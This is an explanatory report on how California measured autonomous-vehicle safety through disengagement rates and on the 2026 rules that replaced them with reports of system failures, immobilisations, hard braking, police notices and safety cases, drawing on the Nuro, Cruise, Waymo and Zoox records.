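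In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues warn against using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. A trend can improve over several years even though some updates make the car worse, and safety depends on whether the latest update did. The forecast can't reflect a new fault until the next failure, which then comes earlier than predicted. One update that made cars worse was Waymo's August 2025 release, after which its cars drove past stopped school buses.

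### Nuro's fall and Cruise's record

Consumer Watchdog's attack on Nuro shows how campaigners use disengagement rates, and it is stronger than most. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog called it "frightening" that Uber would deploy the company's technology after such results. If each takeover was independent of the others, chance can't explain the change. Nuro had 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second, which means that disengagements per mile rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, at 95 per cent confidence.

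The reports can't show whether Nuro's software got worse or its vehicles and routes changed. Nuro had already reached 2,022 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. If the rate measured readiness, Nuro would have made no progress in five years and then become two thirds less ready. Yet by early 2024 it was one of six companies that California allowed to test without a driver, according to The Robot Report.

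Even so, one takeover every 646 miles is reasonable evidence that the cars Nuro tested in 2025, on the routes it chose, still needed a driver, though it doesn't show how the finished robotaxi would perform. Templeton estimates that human drivers have a minor bump about once every 100,000 miles. For Nuro's test cars to match that without their drivers, no more than about one takeover in 155 could have prevented a collision, far fewer than the one in five that Google and Waymo found.

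Consumer Watchdog also quoted RAND's finding that proving safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, and contrasted Nuro's test mileage with Waymo's and Zoox's. By RAND's standard, though, all three companies had driven far too few test miles to prove safety.

Cruise is the clearest warning against trusting a low disengagement rate. In the year to November 2022, its cars drove 863,111 miles with 9 disengagements, or about one every 96,000 miles, according to *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* by the chip designer EnSilica. EnSilica said eight of the nine were to prevent accidents caused by other drivers, and it treated the record as proof of how fast the chips in self-driving cars had improved.

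In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers.

The 2022 figures are consistent with this. Even with no disengagements in all 863,111 miles, the rule of three would have ruled out only event rates higher than one per 288,000 miles. GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024), citing Reuters, reports that Cruise then drove about 2 million driverless test miles in the state in the year to November 2023. If those cars had met trouble as often as Cruise's test drivers had taken over the year before, this would have happened about 21 times with nobody on board to deal with it.

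In the crash, the software also tried to pull over after the car hit a person. A test driver would almost certainly have taken control and kept the car still. That would have added one disengagement to the count, but the company might never have learned from the drive itself what its software would have done.

### What the reports were good for

Some of the companies' objections deserve suspicion. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal in 2020 that a few were valid but others came across as "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. A company that gives the cause only as "manual takeover" has little basis for objecting that readers look only at the total.

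The reports were also public and came out every year, even when the figures made a company look bad. Vogt proposed that regulators and companies instead review large volumes of raw video, which would reveal far more about each event. But outsiders could not have repeated such a review, while they could check the arithmetic in the state's files. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) treated two years of disengagements from those files as reliability data and calculated a rate of around 0.1 per 1,000 miles for both Waymo and Cruise.

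The disengagement rate is most useful for tracking one company over time, provided the company keeps its routes, vehicles and instructions to test drivers roughly the same and records enough takeovers. If a company drives the same distance in two successive years and nothing else changes, a difference as large as that between 10 takeovers and 5 will arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. A difference as large as that between 40 and 20 will arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so a company that reports one has probably changed something. Changes are harder to detect in better cars because they produce fewer takeovers.

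Waymo's figures show both the value of a trend and its limits:

| Year to November | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | About 7,900 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The steady rise to 2020 is consistent with Waymo's cars getting better. The conditions then changed, so the later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Taken literally, the table would mean that Waymo's cars were less ready to drive alone in 2025, when they were carrying the public in several cities, than in 2020.

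Zoox's miles per disengagement rose 36-fold, from about 1,700 in 2019 to 60,682 in 2025. That increase is too large to attribute to luck, and better software probably accounts for much of it.

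## What has replaced the disengagement rate, and what do the newer measures miss?

The year to November 2025 was the last full year of disengagement reporting in California. On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new self-driving vehicle rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the nation. Companies must now report system failures, stuck cars and hard braking instead of disengagements. Police can also send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

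### Why the state dropped disengagements

The California DMV's first draft, published in April 2025, kept disengagement reports. Companies objected that test drivers often take over for routine reasons or out of caution, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that anything has failed. They asked the department to count system failures instead, and it agreed. In its final explanation, the DMV said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

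The objection is fair for a takeover at the end of a shift. It is weaker for precautionary takeovers, because Google's and Waymo's simulations suggested that some of them prevent crashes. The DMV could have required companies to list these separately, but it dropped them from the reports unless the driver was responding to a system failure.

In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 3061, which would have required disengagement reports for deployed cars as well as test cars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The 2026 rules do cover deployed cars, but with different measures.

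### What companies report now

| Measure | Which vehicles | How often | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that lead a person to take over | Test cars with a driver, and deployed cars that need a person ready to take over | Monthly for tests, quarterly for deployed cars | 120 days after the rules took effect for tests, third quarter of 2026 for deployed cars |
| Immobilised cars | Driverless cars, in tests and in service | Monthly for tests, quarterly for deployed cars | As above |
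| Hard braking | Test cars, with or without a driver | Monthly | 120 days after the rules took effect |
| Miles in automated mode | All | Monthly for tests, quarterly for deployed cars | As for system failures |
| Crashes | All | By the federal deadlines | When the rules took effect |
| Police notices | All | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as a priority | 1 July 2026 |

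If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the 120 days ended on 26 August 2026. The DMV does not appear to have published any of the new reports by autumn 2026. The reporting sections set deadlines for companies to file reports, but none for the department to publish them. Takeovers from December 2025 to August 2026 may never appear in a public file, because the old reporting duty ended in April and the new one began in August.

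For crashes, companies send California a copy of the report they already owe NHTSA. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the new state duties overlap with federal ones, but California will keep the June 2025 version of the federal requirements in force even if NHTSA withdraws them.

The mileage reports fill a larger gap because they cover deployed fleets, which the old reports left out. Companies must now report the miles that each deployed vehicle drives in automated mode. But the California DMV's rules for deployed cars don't require companies to break down those miles by road type, so nobody could use them to calculate how often cars enter closed lanes per freeway mile.

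### A working car in the wrong lane

Suppose a test car comes up behind a line of cars waiting at a red light. Its software classifies them, with high confidence, as double-parked, and the car pulls out into the opposing lane. The test driver takes the wheel and steers back. Every sensor and computer is working, and the software has detected no fault.

The old rule required the company to report this takeover if it was needed for safety. The new rule requires a report only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another vehicle system that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis.

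On a narrow reading, the car in the wrong lane has not malfunctioned, because its software worked as designed but was not good enough for the situation. Safety engineers distinguish functional safety, which deals with faults such as a dead camera, from safety of the intended function, which deals with systems that behave dangerously even when they work as designed. The DMV uses both terms elsewhere in the same rules, where it requires evidence on each, so its use of "malfunction" for the monthly reports suggests that it meant faults.

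The definition can also be read more broadly. It includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", but it isn't limited to those. The possible causes listed on the report form include construction, traffic conditions and the actions of other road users. These aren't faults in the system, so the DMV may expect companies to report some cases in which a working system could not cope with the road.

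California DMV's explanation of the definition doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't discuss a system that keeps driving without detecting its own error. The department describes the category as a "malfunction or degradation" and says that the category excludes takeovers with no such cause. It also argues that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures all capture similar scenarios, in which the automated driving system stops driving. The car in the example keeps driving until the test driver intervenes.

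The company will probably decide which reading to use, and it has a reason to choose the narrow one. A company applying to test without drivers has to submit a year of its system failures, so a longer list could count against it.

In the earlier example of a test car that switched to manual 50 times, a company following the narrow reading would report the four faults that the software detected and omit the two takeovers that prevented a crash. Its record would then depend heavily on how well the software detects its own failures, since those it misses may not be counted.

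One clause requires companies to report every system failure, regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened next. A company can therefore no longer leave out a failed sensor by claiming that the car would have stopped safely, but it can still argue that being in the wrong lane was not a system failure.

The monthly reporting deadline could also have been too early to identify the problem with Zoox's unnecessary lane crossings, which the company took more than three months to recognize as a defect. A monthly report is due around the middle of the following month, when an engineer may still regard each crossing as an isolated misjudgement.

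### Hard braking

The braking rule leaves less to judgement because it uses a numerical threshold. A company must report a braking event if all of these conditions hold:

- the automated driving system brakes while it is driving on a public road
- the posted speed limit is 35 mph or higher
- the deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds
- the car loses at least 3 metres per second, or about 6.7 mph

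The last two conditions interact. A car that brakes at 5.1 metres per second squared for exactly half a second slows by only about 2.6 metres per second, so the event doesn't count. For it to count, the car would have to brake at that rate for nearly 0.6 seconds, or at 6 metres per second squared for half a second.

For each braking event, the company reports the kind of object that triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. The company can also answer "no recognized object", and frequent use of that answer would show that a car often brakes for nothing. Disengagement reports did not include these events when the test driver let the car keep driving itself.

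The DMV tightened the threshold after companies commented on the draft. The tighter threshold excludes streets with limits of 25 or 30 mph, where many encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and double-parked vans happen. The DMV feared that reports of harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public, and reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. It also dropped a requirement that companies applying for driverless permits explain each event's cause and their response to it.

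The count also covers only braking by the automated driving system. If a car fails to slow for a pedestrian and the test driver stamps on the brake, the company does not have to report the braking. If the company also decides that nothing malfunctioned, a takeover that may have saved a life does not appear in the monthly reports.

A low braking count is therefore hard to interpret. A car that detects hazards early can slow gently and stay below the threshold, but a car that drives between the cones without braking also stays below it. An investigator could tell these cases apart by comparing the braking record with crashes and police notices, but a ranking based on hard braking alone would repeat the mistakes people made with disengagements.

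### Stuck cars and requests for help

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so companies must report immobilisations instead. An immobilisation occurs when a car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The company must report where the car stopped, for how many minutes, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks or was one of several cars stuck within 50 metres of each other.

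These details would have helped after the San Francisco power cut, but only for cars that somebody had to drive or tow away. A car that blocked a junction for several minutes, then drove on after a remote agent's confirmation, would not meet the definition. The reporting rules are not quite consistent, because companies may report that a car left the lane on a command from a remote assistant, which the definition does not mention. Two companies could therefore count the same stop differently.

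Remote assistance is the closest thing driverless cars have to a takeover, because in both cases a person supplies judgement that the software lacks, but it is far more common. Hubbard's figure of 161,824 remote-assistance stops in three months works out to one for every 206 miles Waymo drove in California. Waymo's test cars in the state averaged 19,234 miles between disengagements in the year to November 2025.

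A car can request confirmation long before there is any danger, so the ratio of more than 90 to one doesn't mean that driverless cars are 90 times less capable. A falling rate isn't necessarily good either, because engineers could halve the number of requests by making the software guess more often.

More useful figures would show how long cars waited, how often an agent's answer changed what the car did, and how often the answer was wrong. The companies Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose even how often their remote staff step in. Small error rates matter at this scale. If agents' answers affected the car in a tenth of Waymo's stops, and one such answer in 1,000 was wrong, there would be about 16 wrong answers in three months in one state. The wrong answer about a school bus in Austin became public because federal investigators examined the case.

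California's new rules do not require companies to report the number of remote assistance requests. A company seeking a driverless permit must describe what triggers them, how quickly staff respond, and the average and longest delays in the connection. It can mark parts of its application as confidential, so the public may see only a redacted version.

### Familiar failures under the new rules

A good test of the new measures is whether they would have recorded the kinds of failure that led to recalls and investigations.

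| Event | Old disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor dies and the test driver takes over | Yes | Yes, as a system failure |
| A test car pulls out round a queue and the driver takes over | Yes, if safety required it | Only if the company considers it a system failure |
| A test car brakes hard for nothing on a 45 mph road | Only if it led to a takeover that safety required | Yes, as hard braking |
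| A robotaxi in public service drives through a coned-off freeway lane | No | Only if police issue a notice, or the car crashes or gets stuck |
| A robotaxi in public service passes a stopped school bus | No | Only if police issue a notice or the car crashes |
| A robotaxi in public service waits in a junction for an agent, then drives on | No | Probably not, unless police issue a notice |
| A robotaxi in public service stops in a lane and a worker drives it away | No | Yes, as an immobilisation |

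The police notice is the only routine measure that can catch a deployed car's error when there is no crash or other sign of trouble. It records the violation, the time and the place. But an officer has to observe the violation first, so the number of notices will depend on where police are and what they choose to pursue. Officers were present when the Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280, but few are around at midnight to see a car go straight from a turn-only lane.

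Besides collecting these counts, the DMV may demand information after a credible report from the public or another agency, including video, the software version and details of every similar incident. A company with deployed cars must also send the state a copy of any federal defect report on the day of filing. These powers suit rare failures better than a monthly total does, because investigators can ask about one kind of situation, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

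### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Counting crashes avoids the hardest problem with counting takeovers, because nobody has to guess what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The data run to January 2025, when Waymo had driven about a fifth of the distance it had driven by June 2026.

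| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The second interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer of them, but the true reduction could have been less than half the headline figure.

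The result also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while many people never tell the police about a crash, so researchers may raise the human figure to compensate. If one human injury crash in three goes unreported, this correction multiplies the recorded human rate by 1.5, and a fleet that is 80 per cent below the corrected rate is only 70 per cent below the recorded one. The correction is reasonable, but its size is an estimate. Researchers also should not compare a fleet that works in dense city centres with drivers on quiet suburban roads.

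An insurance comparison avoids some of these difficulties. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims for Waymo's vehicles with a human benchmark. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Claims depend less on what drivers tell the police, but they largely leave out crashes for which another driver was responsible.

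Waymo's staff took part in both studies, but the results are still worth taking seriously because the studies used different records and both found large reductions. Outsiders can also check the crash count against the reports that companies file with NHTSA. They have had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, so the new quarterly reports would be valuable if the DMV publishes them. Neither study covers enough miles to show that the cars cause fewer deaths.

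### Safer on average, barred from freeways

These reductions are compatible with the DMV's decision in November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, because an average mostly reflects the roads and situations that make up most of the miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles on streets and 5 million on freeways. Human drivers would have 3 injury crashes per million miles on the streets and 1 per million on the freeways. The fleet has 0.6 per million on the streets, 80 per cent fewer than human drivers, and 3 per million on the freeways, three times as many.

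| | Miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Fleet's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 95 million | 285 | 57 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 million | 290 | 72 |

A hypothetical fleet could have 75 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still be much more dangerous than they are on freeways. Waymo's actual freeway crash rate may be good, but the 56.7-million-mile comparison can't show that because it concerns surface streets. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025.

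The same thing happens within freeway driving. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of freeway miles, so a car can drive very well on the rest and still drive towards road workers. Waymo's 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn caused no collisions, so they added nothing to its crash rate. A regulator relying on that rate would have seen the problem only after somebody was hurt.

The California DMV's legal test is instead based on future risk. The DMV defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. A good average in other conditions is no defence, because the test concerns what may happen in that particular condition.

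Before April 2026, the department's main sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now impose narrower limits on the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours of operation, or require a driver on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, the limit applies at once. A company with deployed cars then has five days to request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, and the limit stays in force in the meantime. The state could therefore restrict Waymo's freeway driving without taking its cars off city streets, where the evidence of safety is strongest.

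Recalls now carry a similar risk, because the DMV may immediately suspend or restrict a company's deployment permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's recalls have tended to cover nearly its whole fleet, so this power could in principle apply to almost every car it runs. Local emergency officials can act faster over smaller areas by ordering cars out of a zone such as a fire scene, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

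### Safety cases

A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. Permit applicants now have to describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. For closed freeway lanes, the broad claim might be that the car will not enter a lane where people are working. It depends on several others:

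- the car detects cones and signs early enough to stop or change lanes
- it treats a row of cones as a barrier
- it does not enter the closed lane to avoid a lesser hazard
- if it is unsure, it can stop or get help without creating a new danger

Each claim needs evidence, such as track tests, simulations or road data. A reviewer can then object to a particular step. For example, good evidence that the car recognizes cones would not support the third claim. Waymo named faulty priorities as a possible cause of its May entries.

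California's rules list 14 elements that a safety case should cover, though some apply only to driverless cars. They include the operational design domain, remote operations, cybersecurity, maintenance and the response to crashes. Companies may also describe how their testing covers known and unknown unsafe scenarios. This description is the only part of the new system that deals directly with rare situations, because every other measure counts events that have already happened.

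The safety case matters a great deal because the required mileage is small. Developers of ordinary cars must drive at least 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before they can deploy driverless cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious event rules out only rates higher than about one per 17,000 miles. A strong safety case could justify more confidence, as Zhao and colleagues' calculations suggest, but a weak one would add little, however long it was.

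The DMV asks companies to describe the case and its evidence, but does not require them to submit all the evidence. It can request more information and may consult outside experts. It deliberately prescribes no single standard, reasoning that several recognized approaches exist. Two companies could therefore submit arguments that are hard to compare, and much will depend on the reviewers' skill.

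The DMV also dropped a proposal to require companies to submit a modified safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core elements. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear and that the work would be burdensome. They now provide a description when they apply for a permit or when the DMV asks for one. An update like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses could still reach a whole fleet before the DMV had reason to reread the safety case.
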